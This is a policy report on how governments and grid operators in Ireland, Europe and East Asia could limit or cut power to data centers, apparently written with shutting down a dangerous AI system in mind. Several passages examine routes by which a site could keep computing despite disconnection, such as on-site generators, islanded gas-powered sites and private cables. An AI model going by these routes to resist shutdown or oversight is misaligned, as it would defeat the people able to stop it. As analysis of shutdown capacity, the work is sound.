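Irish ministers have less say over connections than Chinese officials do. A ministerial answer that the Oireachtas published in March 2024 describes the CRU, the energy regulator, as independent and accountable to a parliamentary committee, not to the minister. To keep a particular data center off the grid, a minister would probably have to persuade the regulator or change the law.

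### Why Dublin's grid filled up

About 97 percent of Ireland's data centers are in Dublin, according to *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) explains why the city's grid had capacity for them. The Dublin area had far more people and industry than other parts of the country, so in the 1970s and 1980s grid planners built strong lines to it, including two 400 kV lines from the Moneypoint power station in the west. Data centers later used the spare capacity on those lines. EirGrid now has contracts with data centers for about 2 GW, on an island where demand peaks at about 7.5 GW.

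Large flows of power into the Dublin area now threaten to overload lines and transformers, and short circuits are also a problem. When a line develops a fault, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it until circuit breakers interrupt the flow. Every additional generator makes the surge bigger, and a breaker can fail dangerously if the surge exceeds its rating. EirGrid cannot connect new generators to the 220 kV and 110 kV networks around Dublin until it builds more 400 kV lines, which would let it divide the 220 kV network into sections.

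### The 2021 direction

In November 2021 the CRU saw an "imminent threat to security of supply", according to The Journal's *Energy regulator decides against moratorium on new data centres connecting to grid*. Ireland was building power plants too slowly while data centers kept adding demand. On 23 November the CRU directed both operators to assess each data center by four criteria:

- whether it is in a constrained part of the grid
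- whether it can bring its own dispatchable generation or storage, meaning equipment that runs on instruction, at least equal to its demand
- whether it can use that equipment to draw less from the grid when the operator asks
- whether it can reduce its consumption when the operator asks

The operators could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

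The CRU insisted that this was not a moratorium, though it reserved the right to impose one later. Ireland's enterprise department had told it that a moratorium would be "disproportionate and inequitable" given what data centers contribute to the economy. William Fry's lawyers still call the result a de facto moratorium because the criteria were so hard to meet. Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables* reports that Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry body, applied the same phrase to the four years that followed. Environmental groups that wanted stricter rules also call it a moratorium.

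The lawyers' description seems fair for Dublin. EirGrid had identified the Greater Dublin region as constrained, and nearly every developer wanted to build there. The CRU later acknowledged that the grid operators had been judging location by broad region and told them to look at each site's place on the network. In the rest of the country, a developer with its own power plant could at least argue for a connection.

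Even in Dublin, the direction did more to limit new contracts than overall growth. Companies that already had contracts could keep building and drawing more power, and data centers' share of Irish electricity use kept rising.

### The December 2025 policy

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a new policy for data centers. The 2021 criteria still apply to applications made before that date. The new policy's requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, which is the most power its contract lets it draw from the grid.

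| Import capacity | Generation the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| below 1 MVA | none |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | a generator on the customer's side of the meter that covers the full import capacity |
| 10 MVA or more | new generation or storage on site or nearby, with its own grid connection, that covers the full import capacity |

EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) accepts a plant as "nearby" if it is on the same local network as the data center, meaning the lines between two well-connected substations. Several data centers may share one plant if it is big enough for all of them. A developer can't split a large project into small ones to get the easier terms.

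Every site of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 percent of its annual consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland. Existing wind farms don't count, and neither do projects that receive state support. The developer must reach 80 percent within six years of the day the site first draws power.

The operators make the final decision on whether the grid can take a particular site. If they conclude that it can't, the application ends. However, they must give objective reasons, and EU law limits the grounds for refusal, as Arthur Cox explains.

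EirGrid treats an area as constrained if it would need new infrastructure before a proposed data center could connect. According to EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026), an overload of more than 1 MW on a single piece of equipment is enough to make an area constrained, even if the overload appears only when other equipment is out of service. EirGrid counts planned upgrades in the applicant's favor only if it expects to finish them within three years.

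### The policy's first year

EirGrid published its application procedure on 20 May 2026, seven weeks after the CRU's deadline. A developer that applied that day could expect a connection offer for its data center about seven and a half months later, in early January 2027, if its power plant and wind farms already had offers. If those generation projects had also only just applied, the wait could last until November 2027.

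Some of the rules are still unclear. Lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran point out that one part of EirGrid's document accepts a renewable project that already has a connection agreement, but another part seems to require the project to have gone through a specific application process. In October 2026, an industry lobbyist complained that connection delays were deterring developers and said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026).

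A court could also strike down the policy. Three environmental groups sued the CRU, arguing that its rules breach Irish and European law and would keep Ireland dependent on fossil gas for years. Friends of the Earth Ireland, one of the three groups, reports in *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that the High Court let the case proceed on 27 April. The hearing began in November. The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that the CRU's lawyers denied any breach of climate law and said its primary role was to protect security of supply. EirGrid has warned developers that they apply at their own risk while the case is open.

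### A 100 MW data center in Dublin

EirGrid currently considers the greater Dublin region fully constrained, and it terminates data-center applications in constrained areas. A company whose application is terminated must wait six months before applying again for the same project.

The main obstacle to connecting a new data center in Dublin is that the policy requires the company to connect a power plant too. A conventional generator near the data center would add to Dublin's short-circuit currents, so the company can't connect one. Batteries might not help, because recharging them could overload the lines. In EirGrid's example, a 100 MW data center with 300 MW of storage could draw 400 MW while the batteries recharged.

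If new 400 kV lines removed the constraint, the company would still need a lot of generation. EirGrid works out the amounts for a 30 MVA site, and the same method gives the figures for 100 MW. A site that draws 80 MW on average uses about 701 GWh a year, so 561 GWh must come from new renewables. EirGrid assumes that a wind farm could produce 35 percent of its theoretical maximum, and that the grid has to turn away 30 percent of that output:

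$$\text{wind capacity} = \frac{560{,}640 \text{ MWh}}{0.35 \times 0.7 \times 8{,}760 \text{ h}} \approx 261 \text{ MW}$$

The gas plant has to cover the import capacity after planners discount each source for the times when it may be unavailable. They count 5.6 percent of wind capacity and 86.3 percent of gas-turbine capacity:

$$\text{gas capacity} = \frac{100 - 0.056 \times 261}{0.863} \approx 99 \text{ MW}$$

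With no credit for the wind farms, the gas plant would need about 116 MW. So 261 MW of wind turbines saves the company only 17 MW of gas turbines. Before the data center can draw any power, the project has to go through these stages:

1. The gas plant's developer gets full planning permission and applies for a grid connection. The wind developers apply for theirs, and the data center's developer files a planning application.
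2. The data center's developer meets EirGrid and submits its own application, with letters in which the gas and wind developers commit their capacity. EirGrid makes an offer in about 7.5 to 18 months.
3. The offer is open for two months. In that time the gas plant's developer has to accept its own offer, and the data center needs full planning permission that opponents can no longer challenge in court.
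4. The companies and EirGrid build the gas plant and the connection. If EirGrid is responsible for the connection works, it can apply for planning permission for them only after the contract is signed.
5. Once the gas plant is operating, the data center can start drawing power. If the plant opens in stages, the data center's import capacity rises in step with it.

A signed contract could take 20 months from the application, and construction would probably take years more. The wind farms can come later, within the six-year limit.

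The company might do better in Galway, Limerick or Cork. EirGrid thinks each could take a data center of 50 to 100 MW, or 150 to 300 MW in total. That is at most 5 percent of the 6 GW that developers have shown interest in building. The substations there already have years of work scheduled, so EirGrid advises developers to assume that new connections will be possible only from the mid-2030s. A 100 MW site would also be very large by local standards, since the peak demand of Galway or Limerick is 100 to 150 MW.

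### How much control the policy gives

The policy gives Ireland considerable control over how much data-center capacity it will have in the late 2030s, but much less over how much it will have in the next few years. Data centers used 9.4 TWh in 2025, an average load of about 1.1 GW, but their contracts allow about 2 GW. EirGrid forecasts that existing contracts alone will raise their electricity use to 14.6 TWh in 2034, an increase of more than half.

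The policy also does not control what the computers are used for. EirGrid's procedure applies if a factory becomes a data center, but it has no equivalent rule for a data center that replaces web servers with AI chips and stays within its import capacity. Ireland could therefore gain a lot of AI computing without approving any new connections.

None of this would stop a computation that is already running. The new contracts let EirGrid reduce a data center's import capacity or end its connection, but only if the customer breaks certain conditions. For example, EirGrid may disconnect the site if the gas plant closes and the data center's owner doesn't apply for a lower import capacity. The renewable requirement takes much longer to enforce. For a data center that first drew power in January 2030, EirGrid would assess compliance over the seventh year, 2036, so a penalty would be very unlikely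 before 2037. A minister worried about an AI system couldn't use either condition while the owner complied.

The policy weakens existing controls in one respect, because the newest data centers would be exempt from one of the few procedures the grid operators have for limiting demand at short notice. The operators can order some large customers to reduce their demand in a shortage, but Arthur Cox notes that these orders don't apply to data centers with the required generation. The exemption makes sense for preventing blackouts, because such a site brings as much capacity as it may use.

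### Could the required generators keep a site running?

Irish rules make it harder for data centers of 10 MVA or more to survive a power cut by using a power plant beside the site. The plant must have its own bay in the grid's substation, separate from the data center's. Its electricity goes into the substation and reaches the data center through the data center's own switches. If EirGrid opened those switches, the site would lose the grid and the plant at the same moment. Most data centers ask for two connections, so there would usually be two sets of switches to open.

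The plant also has to sell into the wholesale market that Ireland shares with Northern Ireland. *Storm in a DCCOPP*, a guide to the rules by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that EirGrid, not the data center, would decide when the plant runs. On a windy day, EirGrid might leave it idle while the data center drew power from the grid as usual.

The owner could get around this with a private cable from the plant to the data center. EirGrid wrote its procedure before the government had finished planned legislation on private electricity lines, so the rules for such cables could change. If the law allowed a cable that bypassed the substation, EirGrid would have to stop the plant as well as open the data center's switches to cut its power. EirGrid could instruct the plant to shut down, but it would rely on someone there to carry out the instruction.

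At smaller sites, between 1 and 10 MVA, the generator is on the customer's side of the meter and can supply the computers directly. If it is designed to run without the grid and has enough fuel, it could keep them running after EirGrid or ESB Networks disconnected the site. Ireland's policy may therefore make small data centers harder to shut down than large ones. A 9 MW site could power roughly 33 to 43 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, far too few to train a frontier model but plenty to run copies of one.

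A data center of any size may also have ordinary backup generators. Matheson's lawyers stress that the plant a large site must provide is separate from its backup equipment. The policy gives a large site no obvious new way to outlast a power cut.

### Data centers on the gas network

Some developers have turned to the gas network. A data center with a gas connection and its own generators can run without the electricity grid. Irish officials call such sites "islanded". It is against national policy for these sites to run mainly on fossil fuel, but the December 2025 decision set no specific conditions for connecting them to the gas network.

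The CRU is now worried about gas as well. It found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power plants or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Ireland might struggle to find enough gas in an extreme cold spell.

In June 2026 the CRU proposed that new industrial customers with a peak demand above 50 MW of heat should get only interruptible gas connections. Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules* explains that Gas Networks Ireland, which runs the pipelines, could then curtail their supply when the gas system was under strain, and that they would pay a lower tariff in return. *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (Ní Aodha, 2026) reports that on 29 September the regulator told a committee of the Dáil, the lower house, that it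 had ruled out reduced gas prices for data centers. The CRU may have dropped the lower tariff, or it may have meant the price of the gas itself and not the charge for using the pipes.

This proposal would affect sites that EirGrid can't disconnect. An islanded data center has no grid connection, so the practical way to cut its energy from outside is to stop its fuel. Under an interruptible contract, Gas Networks Ireland would have the equipment and procedures to do that, but it could use them only when gas was short. Sites that connected to the gas network earlier would keep their existing terms. A new site could also avoid the rule by staying below the threshold of 50 MW of heat. At a typical efficiency of about 40 percent, that much heat yields 20 MW of electricity, so a 15 MW data center would be exempt.

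The proposal exempts gas plants that sell into the wholesale market, including those that large grid-connected data centers must provide. EirGrid can still cut those data centers off at the substation.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark paused new grid connections in 2026. A general pause is simpler than the Irish policy because officials don't have to judge each project and developers can't qualify by providing their own power plant. Like the Irish policy, it is limited as a means of control because it doesn't affect data centers that are already connected.

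The Dutch government has used planning law instead of grid rules. In 2022 it barred municipalities from approving new data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of at least 70 MW, except at certain locations in two northern municipalities. A size limit is well suited to restricting frontier AI training, which needs many chips in one place, but the Dutch threshold is high for this purpose. It would not apply to a 60 MW data center, which would hold about 60,000 H100-equivalents if it had as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 in Memphis. That is nearly three-quarters as many as Huawei's site at Horinger.

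## How European transmission operators disconnect customers

Connection restrictions like Ireland's and Denmark's do not affect existing data centers. European grid operators would need other powers to disconnect those, and their fastest ones are meant for grid emergencies. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), known as the emergency and restoration code, sets common rules for preventing blackouts and restarting the grid after them. Britain kept a version of it in its own law after leaving the EU.

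Every transmission operator must have a plan for a grid that is close to collapse. The plan must cover automatic disconnection, in which devices cut customers off, and manual disconnection, which a control room orders. Both can remove a lot of load quickly, but they are poorly suited to cutting off one particular customer.

### Automatic disconnection

European grids run at 50 hertz. When a large power plant fails, the remaining generators slow slightly and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can collapse within seconds. Operators therefore install relays, devices that measure the frequency and open a circuit breaker when it falls below a set value. The European grid code requires operators not to add any deliberate delay, so customers behind the breaker lose power in a fraction of a second.

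Different relays have different settings, so load comes off in steps. An annex to the code sets the limits for each of the separate grids:

| | Continental Europe | Ireland | Nordic countries | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency at the first step (Hz) | 49 | 48.85 | 48.7–48.8 | 48.8 |
| Load disconnected at the first step | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Frequency at the last required step (Hz) | 48 | 48.5 | 48 | 48 |
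| Total load disconnected by then | 45% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Largest allowed step | 10% | 12% | 15% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of a country's total load. Between the first and last steps, the target rises in a straight line as the frequency $f$ falls:

$$\text{target share} = D_1 + (D_2 - D_1) \times \frac{f_1 - f}{f_1 - f_2}$$

Here $f_1$ and $D_1$ are the frequency and share at the first step, and $f_2$ and $D_2$ are the same quantities at the last. By the time frequency falls to 48.5 hertz, a country in continental Europe should have disconnected 25 percent of its load, give or take 7 percentage points, and Ireland should have disconnected 60 percent. The Irish scheme is probably steeper because frequency falls much faster on a small grid, which leaves less time to act.

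These targets count net load, meaning consumption minus any generation on the same lines. If a neighborhood uses 10 MW and its rooftop solar panels produce 8 MW, disconnecting it reduces the load on the grid by only 2 MW. Disconnecting a line that serves only a data center would be much more efficient. But the code lets operators choose which lines to cut, and it is unclear how many data centers have such relays.

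A government couldn't use these relays to cut power to a chosen data center. Continental Europe shares a single frequency from Portugal to Poland, so lowering it enough to trip one site's relay would trip relays in many countries. The scheme can also fail to prevent a blackout, as it did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

### Manual disconnection

Operators disconnect customers manually when lines are overloaded, when the voltage is too low, or when the grid is short of power and help from generators, other users and neighboring countries hasn't been enough. The transmission operator decides how many megawatts to disconnect. It can open its own breakers or give each distribution operator an amount to disconnect. The distribution operator must disconnect that amount "without undue delay", but the code doesn't set a limit in minutes.

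The order specifies how much load to shed and doesn't have to name any customers. Suppose a distribution operator has to shed 60 MW and opens six lines that carry about 10 MW each. One is the line from the earlier example, which supplies an 8 MW data center, a clinic, a cold store and 3,000 homes. The clinic and the data center start their generators, and the data center doesn't lose any computing. The homes have no power for two hours, until the operator restores those six lines and opens six others to share the burden.

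### Disconnecting a single site under EU rules

The code also lets a transmission operator act more selectively, by disconnecting a "significant grid user" when the frequency or the flow on a line goes outside its safe limits. That category includes every customer that takes its power directly from the transmission grid, so it covers the largest data centers. The site must stay disconnected until the operator gives further instructions. The operator can also order users listed in its plan to hold their load at a set level.

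A transmission operator can therefore disconnect one data center and keep it off without asking a minister or a judge, but only to protect the grid. The code allows only necessary measures with the smallest possible effect on users, and operators must act proportionately and without discrimination. If an operator cut off one AI company's site and left an identical site on the same substation running, it would need a technical reason. It would have to give that reason in the written report that the code requires it to send to the regulator within 30 days.

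The owner could complain to the regulator, which normally has two months to decide and can take another two if it needs more information. The code doesn't guarantee reconnection in the meantime. An operator willing to break the rules could therefore stop a computation for weeks before anyone overruled it, if the site had run out of backup power.

### High-priority users

The code lets countries give some large users "high priority" status, which sets special conditions for disconnecting and reconnecting them but is not a blanket exemption. National law can define who qualifies. If it does not, the transmission operator proposes a list, or the principles for drawing one up, and the regulator or another designated body approves the proposal.

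It is unclear whether any European country gives data centers as a class this protected status. Hospitals and emergency services are the usual candidates, and a data center that runs an emergency call system would have a strong case. Britain gave data centers the broader label "critical infrastructure" in September 2024, but that label does not by itself protect a site from rota cuts.

### Mandatory curtailment in Ireland

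Ireland has a separate procedure for large users, called mandatory demand curtailment. It requires them to reduce their own load instead of having an operator open a breaker. EirGrid can order it in a grid emergency, after market measures such as paying customers to use less have not been enough.

EirGrid and SONI's *Demand Control Process*, a procedure that EirGrid shares with the transmission operator in Northern Ireland, shows where curtailment fits. EirGrid's choice depends on how soon it needs the reduction:

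| Time available | Measure in Ireland | How EirGrid starts it |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1 hour | emergency disconnection | phones ESB Networks with the amount and times |
| 1 to 12 hours | mandatory curtailment | e-mails or texts its own customers, and asks ESB Networks to tell its largest ones |
| more than 12 hours | rota load shedding | phones ESB Networks with the amount and times |

If EirGrid had three hours, it would send a message to the data centers. With only 20 minutes, it would use its fastest measure, which is not directed at large users, and ask ESB Networks to disconnect a certain amount of load.

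Curtailment orders can go only to customers connected at 110 kilovolts or above, according to Arthur Cox. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Issue Update and Assessment of Alternative Solutions* (2026) reports that data centers at those voltages drew about 900 MW on average in May 2026. All Irish data centers averaged about 1.1 GW in 2025, so roughly four-fifths of their load could probably be subject to an order. Because the two figures are from different years, the true share may be somewhat lower.

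Sources disagree on how large a cut in demand operators can order. A ministerial answer of May 2024, published by the Oireachtas, gives the limit as 75 percent, with one hour's notice. An earlier draft would have required cuts of up to 50 percent, and customers who failed to comply risked losing all their power, according to Business Post's *Data centres to get one hour’s notice to halve power usage*. Mondaq's *CRU Sets Out Revised Grid Connection Pathway for Data Centres* reports that operators may tell large users to cut their demand to zero in an emergency. The rules may have changed between these accounts, or 75 percent may be the limit operators use in practice, even though the law allows more.

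If EirGrid ordered every data center connected at 110 kilovolts and above to cut its grid draw by 75 percent, demand on the grid would fall by about 675 MW, or 9 percent of the island's peak. The effect on computing could be much smaller. A 100 MW site would have an hour to reduce its draw to 25 MW, and could keep all its computers running by starting 75 MW of generators. If it didn't have enough generators, its owner would choose which computers to switch off, and would presumably protect the most valuable work.

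Data-center operators dislike the measure. *Large Energy Users Connection Policy*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, says it is widely regarded as incompatible with how data centers prefer to run. One likely reason is that operators promise their customers continuous service and would have to rely on generators to provide it.

EirGrid issued no curtailment orders in the year before the May 2024 answer, although there were two system alerts about tight supply that winter. There seems to be no public record of an order since. In 2026 EirGrid started emergency power plants twice, in June and during the solar eclipse in August, according to The Irish Times' *Surge in demand for power forces EirGrid to switch on emergency power* (2026). It is unclear whether it also curtailed large users on those days. Because the procedure has been used so little, it may take longer than its one-hour notice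 suggests.

The December 2025 policy exempts new data centers from curtailment if they have the required generation, but the law firm Philip Lee stresses that this exemption is conditional. If the power plant performs badly, EirGrid can make the data center subject to curtailment again or lower its import capacity. Data center owners therefore depend on a plant that another company may run.

Existing data centers keep their current terms. If one asks for more capacity, the new policy applies only to the extra amount. A campus that grew from 60 to 100 MVA might have 60 MVA subject to curtailment and 40 MVA exempt, which would be awkward to administer if the same switches served both. Because existing contracts cover far more power than data centers use today, most Irish data-center load will probably remain subject to curtailment for years.

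### Faster controls on individual Irish sites

Some Irish data centers have contracts that let EirGrid, the grid operator, reduce their load within minutes. EirGrid's 2020 connection policy let data centers connect in crowded parts of the grid, mainly around Dublin, if they accepted "flexible" connections. Part of such a site's capacity is firm, meaning that the site can normally rely on it. The rest is available only until EirGrid asks the site to stop using it.

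EirGrid's *Flexible Demand Operating Protocol* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The control center sends an electronic signal to the site with a new limit in megawatts, no lower than the firm capacity.
2. The site acknowledges the signal within two minutes.
3. It brings its load down to the limit within five more minutes.
4. If the site doesn't respond, the grid operator disconnects it without further notice.

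The protocol's sample data include a campus with a total capacity of 120 MVA, of which only 20 MVA is firm, so one signal could remove five-sixths of its load. Another sample site has 50 MVA and no firm capacity, so EirGrid could set its limit to zero. At that site's maximum rate of 10 MW per minute, its load would fall to zero in five minutes. These examples are invented, and it is unclear how many real contracts have so little firm capacity.

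This agreement is the closest thing Ireland has to a remote off switch for a single data center. It works in seven minutes, compared with an hour for ordinary curtailment, and doesn't affect the neighbors. EirGrid can require a test every year and can use the agreement before the grid reaches a state of alert. But the agreement covers only generation shortages and local network constraints. It also limits only what the site draws from the grid, so the owner can keep the computers running on generators.

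In summer 2026 EirGrid added another procedure. Suddenly dropping a very large load can disturb the grid, and EirGrid has set 900 MW as the largest sudden loss of load it can safely handle. Most Irish data centers switch to backup power when they detect a voltage dip, and EirGrid estimates that a severe fault could remove 90 percent of their load from the grid at once. That load peaked at about 1,000 MW in June (Sargent, 2026, *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold*).

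Under the new procedure, EirGrid can tell data centers to use less power so that the possible loss stays below the limit. EirGrid sent the procedure to the affected customers on 30 June and expected to be using it in July, according to Arthur Cox's *New Requirements for Transmission Connected Demand Facilities* (2026). Unlike mandatory curtailment, this procedure doesn't depend on a shortage, so EirGrid could order reductions on a windy night with plenty of power if data centers were drawing too much.

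The reductions would probably be modest. If data-center load reached 1,100 MW and nothing else counted toward the limit, EirGrid would need to cut about 100 MW, or 9 percent. Exports to Britain also count, because a fault can interrupt them at the same time as data-center load, but EirGrid already restricts those. The procedure gives EirGrid a routine for telling data centers to reduce load at short notice, but no grounds for shutting one down because of what its computers are doing.

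EirGrid has also proposed a monthly limit on the load of each data center that can't stay connected through faults. The limit would be based on the site's highest monthly use in 2025, and short peaks could exceed it by up to 10 percent. A company could avoid the limit by upgrading its equipment. In July 2026 the CRU was still considering the proposal.

### Britain's rota disconnection plan

Britain's national plan for rationing electricity in a long shortage is the Electricity Supply Emergency Code. It divides customers into 18 "load blocks" with roughly equal demand. Distribution operators would disconnect the blocks in turn, for three hours at a time, on a published schedule. With one block off at a time, demand would fall by about 5.5 percent, and each block would lose power about three times a week. In a worse shortage, operators would disconnect more blocks at once.

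In Britain, the government would activate the plan for rota cuts. NESO, the national system operator, would set the reduction needed, and the distribution operators would open the breakers. Britain last used rota cuts in the 1970s, during disputes with coal miners and power workers.

Some essential sites can apply in advance for protection from the rota. A protected site generally needs its own line, because the operator would otherwise have to keep everyone else on the same line connected too. A large data center often meets this condition more easily than a small clinic, but it would also have to show that its work is essential.

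The published schedule would give an AI company time to prepare, as China's one-day rationing notice does. Even a company without generators could save its training run just before each cut and resume afterward. If one block were off at a time for a full week, the company would lose about nine hours of computing, or 5.5 percent, the same percentage by which national demand would fall.

To stop the site completely, a government would have to keep the site's entire block disconnected, including every other customer in it. A block averages one-eighteenth of Britain's electricity demand, enough for several million people. Disconnecting the site at its own breaker would be far less disruptive, but the rota plan doesn't include this.

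### Who owns and controls the European grids

Public ownership is common among European transmission operators. Germany is the main exception. Its four operators each cover part of the country and have a mix of public and private owners.

| Country | Transmission operator | Owners | Main control rooms | Grid starts at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | EirGrid | state | one | 110 kV |
| Germany | 50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT Germany, TransnetBW | public and private | at least one per company | 220 kV |
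| France | RTE | state-owned EDF and other public bodies | one national, several regional | 63 kV |
| Netherlands | TenneT | state | one national | 110 kV |
| Norway | Statnett | state | one national, plus regional | 132 kV |
| Sweden | Svenska kraftnät | state agency | one national | 220 kV |
| Finland | Fingrid | state majority, pension insurers | one national | 110 kV |
| Denmark | Energinet | state | one national | 132 kV |
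| Great Britain | NESO | state | one national | 275 kV in England and Wales, 132 kV in Scotland |

Most operators also have a backup control room. Germany's four operators have different kinds of owners. The Belgian company Elia owns most of 50Hertz, and the German state bank KfW owns a fifth. Institutional investors own most of Amprion. The energy company EnBW owns just over half of TransnetBW. The Dutch state owned all of TenneT Germany until it agreed in 2025 to bring in outside investors.

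Public ownership probably matters less in Europe than in China. A minister who holds the state's shares in an operator can usually appoint directors, but the shares don't give the minister a right to disconnect a customer. Managers at a state-owned operator might carry out a doubtful order more quickly than those at Amprion, but they would still want to see its legal basis, which depends on each minister's emergency powers.

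The number of control rooms affects how many companies a government has to contact. An order to disconnect one site in Denmark can go straight to Energinet if the site is on its grid. A German order covering sites across the country might have to go to all four of the country's transmission operators. In Britain, NESO directs the transmission grid, but three private companies own the lines, and NESO would have to ask the right one to open the breaker. Each handover should take minutes rather than hours if the staff already know which breaker to open.

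Comparable figures for the share of data centers connected directly to the transmission grid don't seem to exist outside Ireland, but the lowest voltage on each transmission operator's grid gives a rough idea. A 100 MW data center will often connect at 110 or 132 kilovolts. In the Netherlands or Finland, it would usually be the transmission operator's customer, so the national control room could cut it off directly. In Germany or England, the same site would more likely be on a distribution operator's network.

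Many data centers in Frankfurt, Germany's largest data-center cluster, take their power from local networks. The transmission operator could disconnect a substation that feeds part of the city, but to cut off a single data center it would have to call the local network company. That company's staff would then need to find the site's breakers, probably on two separate supply lines.

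## State-run grids in East Asia, Southeast Asia and the Gulf

State ownership of the grid would greatly help China's government cut power to AI data centers, but it would help European governments much less. Grid ownership varies more widely across East Asia, Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Private companies built and ran Japan's regional grids, while in Saudi Arabia one state fund controls both the electricity company and the country's main builder of AI data centers.

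| Country | Owner of the high-voltage grid | Who dispatches it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | regional utilities, mostly private | each utility's grid company |
| South Korea | KEPCO, 51% state | Korea Power Exchange, a separate public body |
| Taiwan | Taipower, state | Taipower |
| Singapore | SP Group, which belongs to the state investor Temasek | the Energy Market Authority, a state agency |
| Malaysia (peninsula) | Tenaga Nasional, a listed company with large state-linked shareholders | a separate unit within Tenaga |
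| UAE (Abu Dhabi) | TAQA, about 90% state | a TAQA subsidiary |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Electricity Company, about 75% state fund | a subsidiary of the company |

### Japan's compulsory limits in 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out many of the power plants that supplied Tokyo, including the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three days later the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), then a private utility, began rolling blackouts. It cut power to groups of districts for about three hours at a time but exempted most of central Tokyo.

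For the summer, the government chose a more orderly method, Article 27 of the Electricity Business Act, which let the industry minister limit customers' electricity use when a shortage would harm the economy or daily life. Japan had last used this provision during the oil crisis of the 1970s. It is now Article 34, according to Japanese Law Translation. It still requires a shortage, so a minister could not use it against an AI system while the grid had power to spare.

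The industry ministry, METI, set out the details on 25 May in *電気事業法に基づく使用制限の具体的内容について* (2011). The order applied to every site in the TEPCO and Tohoku areas with a contract for 500 kilowatts or more. From 1 July, between 9:00 and 20:00 on weekdays, each site had to stay 15 percent below its highest hourly use of the previous summer. TEPCO expected a shortfall of about 10 percent, and the government added a margin for aftershocks and breakdowns at old plants. According to Japan for Sustainability (2011), the government had planned a 25 percent cut but reduced it after industry objected.

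Data centers could apply for a smaller cut or an exemption, depending on how steady their load was. A site whose load varied by less than 10 percent didn't have to cut anything. The required cut was 5 percent if the load varied by 10 to 15 percent, and 10 percent if it varied by 15 to 20 percent. Operators had to apply 14 days in advance, and METI still expected them to save what power they could. Most data centers of the time ran at a nearly constant load around the clock, so many probably had to cut little or nothing.

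An AI training site might not qualify today, because its load can drop sharply between runs. A site that draws 20 MW while training and 14 MW between runs would have to make the full 15 percent cut and stay below 17 MW during the day. In the Phoenix trial, software reduced a cluster's power by more than 15 percent without stopping its jobs.

The limit was even looser for newly opened data centers. METI had no previous summer to compare them with, so it applied the 15 percent cut to their contracted capacity. A new site with a 20 MW contract that was using only 9 MW could have almost doubled its load and still complied. Companies could also meet the target across several sites combined, so a firm could have run its data center at full power if it cut enough at a factory in the same utility's area.

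Under the order, customers reduced their own load rather than having it switched off, and they reported their hourly use to METI within 15 days of each meter reading. With monthly readings, officials might not have learned of a violation for six weeks unless they asked the utility sooner. The maximum fine for a deliberate violation was one million yen, and each hour over the limit counted as a separate violation.

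That would not deter a company with a valuable AI system. A 100 MW site with as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents. If each earned a dollar an hour, a 15 percent cut would cost the company $17,700 an hour, while the fine would be roughly $6,500 at recent exchange rates. A large firm would worry more about a criminal conviction than the fine.

The limit also applied only to electricity from the utilities. Japan for Sustainability reports that Tokyo Dome and Tokyo Disney Resort installed large generators to stay open. A data center could do the same with generators it already had. Still, Tayama's *A Case of Project for Mandatory Curbs on Electricity Use* describes a data-center business that took the threat seriously enough to set up a project to prepare for both the 15 percent cut and more blackouts.

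The government ended the order early, on 2 September in the disaster areas and on 9 September in the rest of TEPCO's territory, according to a health ministry notice to hospitals (2011). It never applied one in western Japan, where utilities were also short of power. Kansai Electric's reserve fell as low as minus 6.2 percent that summer, but Japan for Sustainability reports that officials thought voluntary saving and flexibility were enough.

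Japan therefore had a legal way to limit electricity use at thousands of named sites on private grids, but the compulsory limits took effect 37 days after the announcement. TEPCO's rolling blackouts began within three days and hit whole districts. The state took a controlling stake in TEPCO in 2012, which changed little about either method. The minister's power over customers comes from the Act and applies equally to customers of Kansai Electric, which is still private.

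Japanese officials would probably be at least as gentle with data centers now. In *省エネ・非化石転換法に基づくデータセンター業に係る措置* (2026), the country's energy agency calls them important infrastructure for AI and digital technology. The agency also regulates their energy efficiency.

### South Korea's unannounced blackouts

South Korea's government controls its grid much more directly than Japan's does. KEPCO owns nearly all the lines, from the high-voltage grid to the customer. APEC's *Electricity in Korea* describes how, as part of a plan to break up KEPCO, the government split off six generating companies in 2001 and created the Korea Power Exchange to run the system. The government later abandoned the rest of the plan, so KEPCO still distributes and sells electricity.

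On 15 September 2011 an unseasonable heat wave drove up demand in South Korea while many power plants were closed for maintenance. At 3:11 p.m. the Korea Power Exchange started cutting off one area after another to prevent a nationwide blackout. Each area lost power for 30 to 60 minutes, and the cuts went on for about five hours. According to an AFP report on Solar Daily, more than 1.6 million homes lost power, including 400,000 in Seoul. Mobile phones lost their connections and cash machines stopped working.

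The public had no warning. According to The Korea Times (2011), nearly 2,100 people were trapped in elevators, more than 2,800 traffic signals went dark, and 4,500 factories suffered damage worth 30 billion won (about $26 million). A car hit and killed a boy at an intersection where the lights had failed. The minister in charge of energy accepted responsibility within days and promised an investigation and a process for compensation claims, according to another AFP article on Solar Daily.

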